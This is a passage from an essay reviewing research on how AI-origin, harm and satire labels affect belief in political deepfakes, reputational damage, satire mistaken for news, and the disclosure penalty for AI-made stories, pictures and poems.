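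People who read the general reminder were no more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but they rated Carter much less guilty. The reminder also lowered guilt ratings for the real video, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. For the same reason, a comedian would do better to label the umbrella clip itself than to put a notice about deepfakes on the account's profile.

Most participants who recognised a deepfake cited something in the video, such as visual flaws. In the third experiment, only 6 of the 30 people who read the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake mentioned the warning as a reason. As AI video improves, viewers will notice fewer flaws and have to rely more on the label.

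### Were viewers judging a character?

Clark and Lewandowsky raise a serious doubt about their own results. Carter does not exist, so participants were watching a fictional man in a video that was fake within the fiction. People who watch a crime film will say that the villain is guilty, although they know an actor is playing him. If participants answered in the same way, they were describing a story and had not misjudged the evidence.

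The researchers reply that participants discussed the evidence in their written explanations and that none seemed confused about the layers of fiction. But the explanations are only weak evidence that participants understood the set-up. One participant wrote "He admitted that he took the money", which somebody would write whether they had been fooled by the deepfake or were describing a character in a film. The control group shows that the confession caused the judgements, but not how participants understood the question. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend that future studies check whether participants are aware of the fictional set-up.

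The same doubt applies to a larger follow-up by a team that included both researchers. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run crash, including a comment on road safety by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Most then watched a deepfake of a supposed witness who says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Some of them first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". This warning combined an origin label with a harm label.

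The warning lowered guilt ratings, but people who had read it still thought Whittaker guiltier than people who never saw the video did. The researchers then tried to weaken the accusation further by making the witness less credible. In the first experiment they gave her an Indian accent, expecting British participants to trust her less, but they trusted her more. The researchers suggest that flaws in an AI voice may be easier to hear in a familiar accent.

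In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The attack on her character lowered guilt ratings. But even with both the attack and the warning, the deepfake kept about half the effect it had when she was introduced as a doctor and there was no warning.

Spearing and colleagues attribute this to people's discomfort with gaps in their mental picture of an event. Someone who discards the fake witness's story no longer knows who was driving, and nobody offers another suspect, so they fall back on the only answer they have. Another possibility is that participants treated the case like a detective story, in which a politician who turns up early and is later accused probably did it.

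If the mental-picture explanation is right, viewers should find the false claim in the umbrella clip easier to discard than an accusation. Once they learn that the mayor announced no tax, nothing is left to explain. A fake confession to an unsolved crime would be harder to discard, because viewers who saw an AI-origin label would still not know who committed the crime.

Both studies also used hard-to-miss warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video. The small icon that the European Commission's Code allows beside a satirical video would probably do less to reduce the video's influence.

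### What fakes do to real politicians

Experiments with real politicians avoid much of the problem with invented characters. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues tested more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021 (*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, 2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), Americans saw either a genuine address or a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a genuine address or a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

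Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported the politicians. The clips did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. Some participants saw a point-by-point fact-check after the video, which made them believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.

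Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, though watching the clip twice had increased it among the Americans. A satirical clip seen once, long before a vote, may therefore have little effect, but sharing it repeatedly in the days before the vote could increase that effect.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports similar results from Austria. The researchers showed 802 people a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real clip of her discussing Christianity and peace. Another saw a deepfake in which she says that refugees from Ukraine who are Christian are particularly welcome. On a seven-point scale, people rated the deepfake's credibility at 2.37 and the real clip's at 3.78. Those who saw the deepfake nevertheless agreed more strongly that she favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47) and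 rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). The differences were small, and there was no clear effect for three other false statements about the EU and refugees.

An exaggerated fake may do more damage to a reputation than a subtle one. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested plausible and implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. It found that people considered the implausible ones less credible, but that these hurt the politician more. The EU's lighter disclosure rule counts exaggeration as a sign that a work is evidently satire. Exaggeration does help viewers see that the event is invented, but it may not protect the person in the video. The experiment did not present the deepfakes as jokes, so audiences might react differently to comedy.

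In contrast, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage fake videos did to a politician's reputation, and in some cases eliminated it. Some of the study's 2,085 participants saw fake videos suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Videos made with simple editing did as much damage as those made with AI.

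The results may differ because the fact-checks had different amounts of false belief to correct. Dan used a fictitious politician, so participants knew little about him beyond the alleged scandal, which the fact-check debunked. Viewers of the Pelosi and Buma videos already doubted what they had seen, so a correction could add little. The videos probably left an unpleasant impression that did not depend on believing them. If so, harm labels can repair reputations when the damage comes from a false belief, but do much less otherwise.

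These studies tested notices stronger than the small AI-origin label that European law requires, or relied on viewers' own doubts. None tested the label itself, but it is unlikely to protect reputations any better.

### Arguments that work whoever wrote them

Some influence survives disclosure because it never depended on deception. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to read an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose policies on which few people held firm views and corrected any factual errors in the messages. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

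On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the messages' persuasive effect differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. The data rule out an average difference much larger than two points in either direction. Older participants responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-generated than to those labelled as human-written, but other groups showed no such pattern.

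Unlike a confession, which is evidence only if the person made it, a good argument for paying athletes is equally good if a computer wrote it. Readers who saw the label and were still persuaded may have made no mistake. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes disclosure will limit mass persuasion, because a campaign could publish thousands of accurately labelled messages and lose little of their effect.

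A viewer can accept the umbrella clip's criticism of the mayor while knowing that AI made the pictures, so an AI label would probably not stop the criticism from persuading people. It might spoil the timing of the joke, though. Nobody seems to have tested this on satire, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that labels might matter more for messages that imitate a personal, human style.

### Stories that readers know are invented

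Novels and films also change what people believe, and labelling them as fiction does little to prevent this. Green and Brock (2000) studied the effect in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, using "Murder at the Mall", a story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The story came from a non-fiction book but could pass for fiction.

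In their first experiment, 97 students read the same text in one of two forms. One looked like a newspaper report, with a bold statement that the events had recently happened. The other looked like a piece in a literary magazine, with a bold statement that it was a short story and that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. The students then answered questions such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

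The students' answers did not differ reliably between the two versions. Transportation, or how absorbed a reader becomes in a story through attention, mental images and feelings, mattered more. More absorbed readers gave answers closer to what the story implied. Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers are reluctant to stop and dispute what a story implies, and that its events can feel like real experience.

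One small experiment cannot rule out a modest effect of the label, and about a third of the students could not correctly say whether they had read fact or fiction. Among those who could, the results were much the same, except that fiction readers thought violence slightly more common than non-fiction readers did. In the same paper's later experiments, two of which had more than 250 participants each, fact and fiction labels also generally made no difference. *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (Chung, Garst and colleagues, 2006) found the same for a speech that 392 students read either as a real event or as a dramatic creation. Students examined the speech more critically when they thought it was real, but it persuaded them equally.

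Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, went further and told some readers that the mall story was a fake. By this they meant an untrue story whose author had claimed that it was true, as Janet Cooke did with "Jimmy's World". They tested 186 British adults, some of whom read an unrelated story instead. Higher scores on their seven-point scale meant that people thought psychiatric patients were more dangerous:

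| What readers learned beforehand | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 3.90 |
| Mall story, introduced as a fake | 4.46 |
| Mall story, introduced as non-fiction | 4.79 |
| Mall story, introduced as fiction | 4.94 |

The story had about half as much effect when it was labeled a fake as when it was labeled fiction. Overall, the difference between the fake and non-fiction versions could be due to chance, but it was clear among people who enjoy thinking hard. People who read the story as a fake were also less absorbed in it. In a separate survey, students said they trusted fiction less than news, and fakes least of all. Readers therefore understand what "fiction" means, but they still learn from a story labeled that way.

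If this carries over to satire, a genre label should leave more of a satirist's criticism intact than a harm label would.

Readers of fiction also pick up plain factual errors. If a story mentions in passing that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia, some readers will later give that answer in a quiz. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to prevent this. Warning students about errors did not help, nor did giving them easier stories that left them more spare attention. Asking them to check every sentence for errors helped, but Dreyer (2013), summarising the study, reports that students still repeated about 5% of the errors they had spotted.

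It is not clear how people normally keep stories and facts apart. One explanation is that they remember where they learned something, but *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that this alone cannot explain it. Green and Appel (2024) describe people as changed by a story "at least temporarily", which leaves open how long the change lasts.

This evidence does not support requiring an AI-origin label on novels. Learning that AI wrote a thriller does not help a reader tell which of its claims about psychiatric patients are false, and a human novelist can spread the same errors. The case for such a label has to be based on fairness instead.

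### What a label leaves for the person mocked

Labelling a satire in which a mayor announces an umbrella tax should make more people realise that he never announced one, but some of them may still think less of him afterwards. Whether that is a harm depends on why they think less of him.

Political satire exists largely to change people's opinions of the powerful, and that is a legitimate purpose. A drop in a politician's ratings therefore does not prove that anyone has suffered an injustice. A rule that treated every loss of reputation as harm would condemn effective satire along with dishonest fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes a study of catalogued political deepfakes, which found that most were not intended to mislead. Some mocked politicians with absurd humour, and others promoted causes or tried to improve a candidate's image.

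A useful test is whether the criticism still makes sense once people set the invented event aside. If the mayor really has introduced several unpopular charges, the umbrella clip makes a fair point about him even though the speech is fictional. The fake bribe confession fails this test. If John Carter were a real official who had taken no bribe, any lasting suspicion of him would rest on invented evidence. Many clips fall in between, and the experiments do not help much in classifying them, because a drop in ratings does not show which kind of influence caused it.

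Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that labels are not enough and that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. That is reasonable for a fabricated confession with no satirical point. But applying it to every deepfake of a politician would also remove the umbrella clip, and much of the influence that clip keeps after disclosure is criticism the comedian is entitled to make. Clark and Lewandowsky also note that people may respond differently to satirical deepfakes than to serious ones, so their results are a weak basis for banning satirical ones.

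Invented accusations are better handled by laws that address the accusation itself, such as defamation law, whether someone used AI or an impressionist. But a judgment months later would not help a candidate much if the election came first. Labels could also make these cases harder to win. In the United States, Falwell lost partly because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, and a clear notice on a video would support the same defence. A label could therefore protect a satirist in court even though the clip still did some damage to the person mocked.

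That harm is probably acceptable when the target is a mayor, since politicians choose public life and can answer back. A private citizen whose face appears in a similar clip has not chosen public life, and has a stronger claim to have the clip taken down even if it is clearly labeled.

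## When satire is taken for fact

Viewers who recognise the umbrella clip as satire can decide whether it is fair to the mayor, but those who take it for news can't, because they think the tax exists. Three communication researchers spent six months asking Americans about widely shared false stories, and reported in Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* that many people believed claims satirists had made up. They were replying to an argument often made by satirists and their defenders, that nobody could make this mistake. The columnist David French, for example, called a story from The Babylon Bee "obvious satire. Obvious." after the fact-checking website Snopes checked it in July 2019.

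### How people recognise a joke

People can usually tell satire from news by who published it, how far it exaggerates, what they already know about the subject, and the setting. Any of these clues can disappear when somebody cuts, translates or reposts the work.

The publisher's name is the quickest clue that a story is satire. The Onion is fairly well known, and many satirical sites state somewhere that their stories are invented. In early 2021 the visual-effects artist Chris Ume and the impersonator Miles Fisher made deepfakes of Tom Cruise playing golf and performing a magic trick. They posted the clips on a TikTok account named DeepTomCruise, which should have made it clear that they were fake. But some viewers thought the clips were authentic once they began to spread more widely, according to Ajder and Glick (2021) in *Deepfake Tools of the Trade*, an excerpt from *Just Joking!*, a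 report on deepfakes and satire.

Exaggeration is more durable because it is part of the work. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, mention satirical stories from 2020 in which Joe Biden spoke in tongues at a campaign event and Donald Trump punched a baby. Few people would need a label to recognize these as satire. The Onion's story that John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, had called an attack on two Saudi oil tankers "an attack on all Americans" is much closer to what a politician might say.

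Real events can also be so absurd that exaggeration is a poor sign of satire. In March 2025 somebody in a Pikachu costume ran past riot police at a protest in Turkey, and the video went viral. *How AI Ate Satire*, by anlen and Cizek, describes the AI versions that soon followed, in which Pikachu waved a protest flag or appeared with Batman and the Joker. A viewer who rejected everything ridiculous would have rejected the genuine video too. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett suggest that something similar happens in American politics, where people used to outrageous behaviour by politicians find outrageous claims plausible.

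Viewers also need to know something about the subject. Poulsen and colleagues explain that people unfamiliar with an event are unlikely to notice where the satirical version departs from it. Residents who remember the mayor's last three new charges will see what the umbrella tax is making fun of. A foreign viewer knows nothing about those charges and probably can't hear that the delivery is slightly off, so even accurate subtitles could fail to convey the joke.

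Knowing the subject does not always help people recognize satire, because they may prefer another reading. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked conservatives by playing a conservative pundit. Many conservative viewers thought he sincerely held those views and was mocking liberals. They knew the politics well but may have misread the act because being the target is unpleasant.

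Of the clues that a piece is satire, the setting is the easiest to lose. A studio audience laughs at the punchline of a television sketch, but a satirical article has no laughter and copies the layout and tone of news. Newspapers and broadcasters could label a parody or have a presenter introduce it, but Ajder and Glick point out that parodies on social media often reach people as fragments.

Cutting a disclosure from a video can be disastrous even when the original was not a joke. A public education film from Pakistan showed two men on a motorbike snatching a child from a street cricket game. One of the actors then held up a sign telling viewers to look after their children. In April 2018 a version without that ending spread on WhatsApp in India, where people took it for footage of a real kidnapping. Mobs killed at least nine innocent people over the following eight weeks. The film-makers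 had disclosed that the scene was staged, but only at the end, so a single cut removed the disclosure.

### How many people believe it

The 2019 survey is the best measure of how often people believe claims that began as satire. Every two weeks for six months, Poulsen and colleagues picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories and asked a panel of more than 800 Americans about the claims in them. Of the 120 falsehoods, 48 came from satire. The researchers had not planned to study satire, but it kept appearing among the most shared stories.

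The Babylon Bee was the source of 23 falsehoods. At least 15% of Republicans described eight of these as "definitely true", including a claim based on made-up quotations from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. Nine falsehoods came from The Onion, which fooled Democrats more often. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, a White House counsellor, had questioned the value of the rule of law. Across the survey, people believed satirical claims less often than other false claims.

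The participants saw only the claims, not the articles. A Democrat who was sure about Conway might have misread The Onion, heard the story from a friend who had misread it, or never come across it before and thought it sounded like Conway. The figures therefore do not measure the share of readers who mistake a satirical article for news. They also include only people who were certain, leaving out those who thought a claim was probably true.

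The survey does capture belief that spreads by word of mouth, which an experiment with articles would miss. A label on a satirical clip about the mayor taxing umbrellas can't help someone who only hears the claim from a neighbour.

Comments under a video are a worse measure of whether viewers were fooled. Comedy deepfakes on TikTok attract many comments that appear sincere, but *How easy it is to manipulate us*, an analysis of such comments in Ukraine, reports that it is hard to tell whether the commenters were fooled or trolling. The same problem applies to the screenshots of seemingly gullible replies that people often share as proof that satire fools the public.

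In an experiment published in 2020, two researchers at Loughborough University tested the effect of removing the reveal from a deepfake. They used a video that BuzzFeed had released in April 2018, in which Barack Obama appears to call Trump a "dipshit" before the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele providing the voice. The video ends with a warning about deepfakes. It is closer to a public service announcement than to satire, but like a deadpan joke, it fools viewers and then reveals the trick.

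The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to one of three versions and asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name:

| Version | Yes | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult alone, 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| The first 26 seconds, without the reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| The whole video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Cutting the reveal left more people unsure whether Obama had made the insult, but it did not clearly make more people believe he had. The small differences in "yes" answers could be due to chance. About one in six viewers who watched Peele explain the trick still answered "yes". The question used the word "ever", so some may have been thinking of what Obama might have said in private. Every group also saw some version of the video, so it is unknown how many people would have answered "yes" without it.

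People who answered "don't know" also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-step scale. The cut versions raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, so the uncertainty they caused lowered average trust by about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175). That is a tiny effect for one video, but a feed contains many. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but not uncertainty, so the evidence that uncertainty lowers trust is weaker than the evidence that the cut versions raised uncertainty.

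If the umbrella clip followed the same pattern, the stranger's repost would leave more people unsure whether the tax is real than convinced that it is. But the share of people who are fooled could well be higher. A new local tax is much easier to believe than an insult from Obama, who was known for composure, and AI video has improved greatly since 2018.

### What the word "satire" achieves

In 2019, Garrett and Poulsen compared flags on inaccurate political posts, which included warnings from fact-checkers, warnings from other users, and notices that the publisher described its own work as humour. The humour notice was "uniquely effective", according to Ohio State News. People who saw it were less likely to believe or share the story, and they said they valued the warning. They also found the source less credible, which is the right reaction to a satirical site if credibility means reliability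 as news.

The publisher's own admission probably worked best for two reasons. Readers who like the publisher can take its side against a fact-checker's accusation, but they have nothing to dispute if the publisher says it was joking. The admission also explains why the false story exists, which fills the gap that Spearing and colleagues think a bare warning leaves in people's understanding of events.

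These results cover belief, sharing, credibility and how useful people found the warning, but not whether people still laughed, so they show only one side of the trade-off between informing strangers and preserving the joke. The fall in willingness to share hurts satirists, who depend on sharing to find an audience. It isn't clear how much of that fall came from people who would have shared the story as news, and an honest satirist should be glad to lose those shares.

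Platforms have tried labelling satire. Facebook tested a satire tag years before the 2019 comparison, and in 2021 it began telling some American users when a post came from a "satire page". Google News has also labelled some satirical content. These labels depend on the platform knowing the publisher, so they work for The Onion and much less well for a new comedy account. They are also lost when someone downloads a post and uploads it again. If a stranger reposts the umbrella clip, the stranger appears to be its publisher, and the platform has no satire page to identify.

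Tynan Files' *When satire kills* quotes Eric Effron, editorial director of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Effron says that many viral falsehoods began as properly labelled satire, and that other people dropped the label because they missed the joke or chose not to acknowledge it. Musk reposted the Harris parody without the word "parody". A genre label protects the people the satirist reaches directly, who usually need it least.

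No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a genre label on AI-made satire. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about process and harm. The effect of the word "satire" on the umbrella clip therefore has to be inferred from its effect on text posts, but a realistic video of a person speaking may be harder to dismiss than a headline.

The closest experiments are in *I know it's a deepfake* (2024). Lu and Yuan showed Americans deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposite sides on climate change, with or without an AI disclaimer at the start. Across two experiments with 2,808 people, the disclaimer significantly affected how well viewers understood the videos and whether they recognised them as parody. Both were linked to how much viewers enjoyed the videos, dismissed the message as a joke, and argued against it. A notice that mentions only AI can therefore change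 how viewers read the humour.

Satirical deepfakes can also correct false beliefs. Lu's *Fighting fake news with fake faces* reports an experiment with 1,346 people, using deepfakes in which somebody who had spread misinformation took it back. Serious, purely humorous and satirical versions all reduced belief in the false claims. A rule that discouraged satirical deepfakes would therefore remove some useful ones too.

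### "AI" or "satire" on the reposted clip

Suppose the comedian is willing to put one short notice on the umbrella clip. "Made with AI" and "Satire" would help the stranger's followers in different ways:

| | "Made with AI" | "Satire" |
|---|---|---|
| What a stranger learns | Software made or altered the footage | Somebody is joking about the mayor |
| What remains unclear | Whether the tax is real | Whether the mayor really spoke these words |
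| After a repost | Gone unless it is in the picture, but a platform may restore it from a hidden mark | Gone unless it is in the picture |
| Effect on the joke | Makes viewers suspicious | Gives it away |
| Value to a hoaxer | Little, since it invites doubt | An alibi |

"Satire" is a more useful label than "Made with AI" for somebody worried about paying the tax, because "Made with AI" would be just as accurate on the mayor's dubbed announcement of a real tax. But comedy programmes often joke about genuine footage, so a viewer who sees only "Satire" could conclude that the mayor gave the speech and the comedian was mocking it. From "AI satire", viewers can tell that the speech was generated and the tax is a joke, and the label takes up hardly more room than either of the others.

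If a repost drops the AI-origin label, a platform may be able to restore it from the hidden mark, but a lost "satire" label has no such backup. A satirist could in principle record the genre in the file's signed metadata, but platforms would have to read it, and they would have only the satirist's word that it was accurate.

Artists disagree about whether a visible notice harms their work. Stephanie Lepp's *Deep Reckonings* shows synthetic versions of men such as the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh reconsidering their own conduct. Lepp put watermarks on the videos and disclaimers before and after them, and told an interviewer that the medium is powerful because viewers know it is fake and are still moved. Bill Posters, who co-created *Spectre*, in which deepfaked celebrities boast about manipulating social media users, thinks an introductory text weakens the work. Ajder and Glick, who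 report both views, conclude that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution".

The difference between the two works may explain the disagreement. An imaginary confession by Kavanaugh can interest viewers who know from the start that it is fake, but *Spectre*, like the umbrella clip, relies on realistic performances. For such works, the best compromise is probably a visible notice in the corner of the picture, with no announcement beforehand. The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used a similar mark when its makers replaced the faces of 23 people in danger. A faint halo around each head reminded viewers of the alteration without distracting them, and it remains in any copied excerpt. Because the film did not depend on a joke, it shows only that a permanent mark in the picture need not ruin a work.

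A label in the picture also helps satirists keep platforms from removing their work. Moderators and automated filters work from the same fragments that everyone else sees, and may misclassify a parody as a deceptive fake and remove it.

### "It was only a joke"

A genre label such as "satire" can inform an audience, but people who deceive on purpose can also use it to excuse a fake. *DEEPFAKES AND SATIRE REPORT RELEASED* introduces *Just Joking!*, a report by WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, and MIT's Open Documentary Lab. The report covers more than 70 deepfakes. Some were strong satire of authoritarian leaders, while others used comedy "as both a sword and a shield", attacking marginalised communities while avoiding blame. People tend to offer the excuse after a video has spread and done harm.

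Older cases show a simple version of the tactic. *How satire is used to excuse disinformation in elections* describes a British Twitter account linked to a website with a satire disclaimer. Nobody who saw the account's posts in a feed would have known about the disclaimer. During the election Jair Bolsonaro won in Brazil, almost 100 accounts took names such as "Gobo News" and "Monica Bengamo", one or two letters away from the names of a real broadcaster and a real journalist. A parody account needs people to notice the difference in the name, but these names were hard to tell from the real ones at first glance.

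Recent cases involve people with much more power. In September 2025 President Trump posted an AI-altered video of the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. It put a sombrero and moustache on Jeffries, and a fake Schumer voice said that Democrats hoped to win over illegal immigrants with free health care. Jeffries called the video racist. Vice President JD Vance said it was funny and the president was joking.

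In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing. Federal agents had arrested Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a Minnesota church. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which her face was calm. When people objected to the alteration, a White House official replied that "the memes will continue".

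In a third case, by contrast, hardly anyone could have mistaken the satire for real footage. In February 2025 Trump posted an AI video of Gaza rebuilt as a beach resort with a golden statue of himself. Solo Avital, the film-maker who made it, later said that it was satire about Trump's plans for Gaza and that Trump had used it without the makers' knowledge. In Trump's repost, the criticism was lost and the video looked like an advertisement for the plans.

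The *Just Joking!* project offers no formula for separating these cases. WITNESS and MIT Open Documentary Lab's *¡Es broma! Deepfakes, sátira y las políticas de los medios artificiales* (2021), its executive summary in Spanish, ends with open questions about consent, labelling, intent and harm. It asks, for instance, whether people in power need to consent to a deepfake, and whether poor fakes that mislead only some viewers deserve the same treatment as fakes made to deceive. Three practical questions follow from these concerns, and they separate the cases fairly well:

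| Case | Whom does it mock? | Could viewers tell it was invented? | When was the joke apparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer and Jeffries video | Two powerful politicians, and immigrants | The sombrero, yes; the voice, less surely | From the start, in the picture |
| Armstrong photograph | A person the government had just arrested | No | Only after complaints |
| Gaza video, as Trump posted it | Originally a president; after the repost, nobody | Yes | Only once its maker explained it |
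| Umbrella clip, on the comedy account | A mayor | Yes, from the caption and the account | From the start, in the caption |

The Armstrong photograph fails on every count. It misrepresented how a real person behaved during her arrest, it exaggerated nothing, and it ridiculed someone with far less power than the office that posted it. Calling it a meme afterwards did not help its first viewers recognise it as one.

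The Schumer and Jeffries video is a harder case. The sombrero was plainly a joke, but the fake Schumer voice repeated an accusation that Republicans were making seriously in a dispute over government funding. Some viewers could have laughed at the sombrero and still believed that Schumer had admitted the accusation was true. Calling the video a joke is therefore a weak defense of the voice, though a fair one of the hat. A small "AI-generated" label would have helped more than a "satire" label, because viewers needed to know whether Schumer had said those words.

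Whether a work or post signalled humour before people complained is a better test than the intention of whoever made or posted it, because intention is hard to prove and anyone can check the timing. The signal also has to be where viewers will see it. The British account would pass a test of timing alone, since its disclaimer already existed on another website. The EU's requirement that satire be "evidently" satirical avoids this weakness because it depends on what the audience can perceive. It would exclude the Armstrong photograph, however sincerely somebody called it a meme. Organised deceivers could still attach a visible "satire" notice to every fake, an enforcement problem that a later section covers.

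Some jokes are cruel even when they deceive no one. In January 2026, *'Digital desecrations'* (Mantzarlis, 2026) described AI videos mocking the death of Renée Good, whom a federal immigration agent had shot in Minneapolis that month. A notice reading "AI satire" would have stopped people from mistaking the videos for real footage, but it would not have helped her family. The mockery itself causes that harm, so platforms have to deal with it through their rules on harassment and on the dead, whether or not AI made the video.

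## How disclosure changes the judgement of stories, pictures and music

An AI-origin label can lower people's opinion of a work even when nobody risks believing anything false. Many readers like the same story less once they learn that AI wrote it. Researchers call this the disclosure penalty, meaning that people rate the same work or person lower, or trust them less, when they find out that AI was involved.

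The penalty for disclosing AI use is the main way a disclosure duty harms honest artists. It is also the best evidence that audiences care whether a person made what they read, watch or hear, so both sides of the argument about labelling art can cite it.

### One story with three author lines

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) ran a small version of the standard experiment. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summer stories of about 200 words each. They gave each participant one story and randomly assigned its byline: "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or none. Participants rated the story's creativity and originality, how much they enjoyed it, and how likely they were to recommend it.

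Participants read the same words under different author lines. If the researchers had instead compared a human's story with an AI's, a lower score for the AI story might only have shown that it was worse. They assigned the lines at random, so the groups should differ in taste only by chance, and any rating gap too large to be chance must come from the author line. The method requires deceiving participants, since J. Taylor wrote nothing, and the researchers explained this to them afterwards.

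The design cannot show how well AI writes. Most versions also compare an AI label with a human one, whereas a disclosure law adds an AI label to work that would otherwise have none. If a human byline raises ratings above what an anonymous work would get, the usual comparison exaggerates how much the law harms artists.

### Pictures

Most pictures online have no label, so viewers guess whether a person or an AI made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the guesses of 11,123 people who took a test on a popular blog in late 2024. The test showed 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and half the participants got 60% or less right. At the end, participants were asked to name their favourite picture.

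People called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The pattern held for all 50 pictures. People with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites less often than admirers of AI art did (47% against 60%). But in every opinion group, a third to two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made.

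These data do not show which judgement came first. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Some may have picked a favourite from the pictures they had already judged human-made. A second dataset makes it less likely that this last explanation accounts for the whole link. In a poetry experiment that Porter and Machery published in 2024, 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing "human", even though the AI poems had higher ratings.

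An exemption for art would therefore lead many people to credit a human artist who does not exist, and they would make this mistake most often with the works they like best. The mistake is unlikely to harm anyone, whereas believing in the umbrella tax could. But it is still a false belief, and a seller can profit from it.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, another study from October 2026, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed AI-made and real faces with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Real and AI-made faces produced equivalent brain responses. Labels drew attention within a fraction of a second, and wrong labels produced a signal associated with reassessing what one sees. A later signal, associated with emotional engagement, did not change. People looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances,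 but not for longer overall.

That study used faces rather than artworks, and it was small enough that it could have missed modest effects. Still, the results fit the idea that a label changes how people examine and interpret an image more than their first feeling about it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on paintings in *Where does the bias begin?*. They generated 200 paintings and kept 94 that people in a pretest could not reliably identify as AI-made. Participants liked a painting less when it was labelled as AI-made than when it was labelled as human-made.

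In a second experiment, some participants had to remember a four-digit number while looking at each painting, which left them less attention for working out what it meant. The penalty for the "AI" label was much smaller among these participants. In the third, descriptions of about 30 words, like those on a gallery wall, narrowed the gap, more by making the paintings interesting than by increasing immediate pleasure. The first experiment had only 65 participants and showed an "AI" painting beside a "human" one, which probably encouraged people to compare the labels. But it is plausible, as the researchers conclude, that viewers try less hard to find meaning in a painting when they think nobody meant anything by it.

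In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues found that people gave the same paintings lower scores for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when they were labelled as AI-made.

### Stories and poems

The largest body of evidence on creative writing comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, reports a total of 27,491 participants. In most of the experiments, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and were told that either AI or a person had written it. Believing that AI wrote a piece lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. At that rate, a story that would score 5.0 out of 7 with a human byline would score about 4.7 with an AI one.

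Raj and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty, but nothing they tried reliably reduced it. They varied the narrator, form and mood of the writing. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, but a follow-up did not clearly confirm this. They also asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence, had some read an article about AI's impressive abilities, and gave the AI a name and a gender.

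Describing the work as a collaboration didn't help either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read one of five prize-winning stories from a magazine's competitions, published from 2018 to 2022 and presumably written without AI. The stories lost 0.39 points of appeal both when readers thought AI had written them and when they thought a person had written them using AI. A false AI label therefore makes good human writing less appealing too, and a story may lose as much appeal when its writer admits to some help from AI as when AI wrote all of it.

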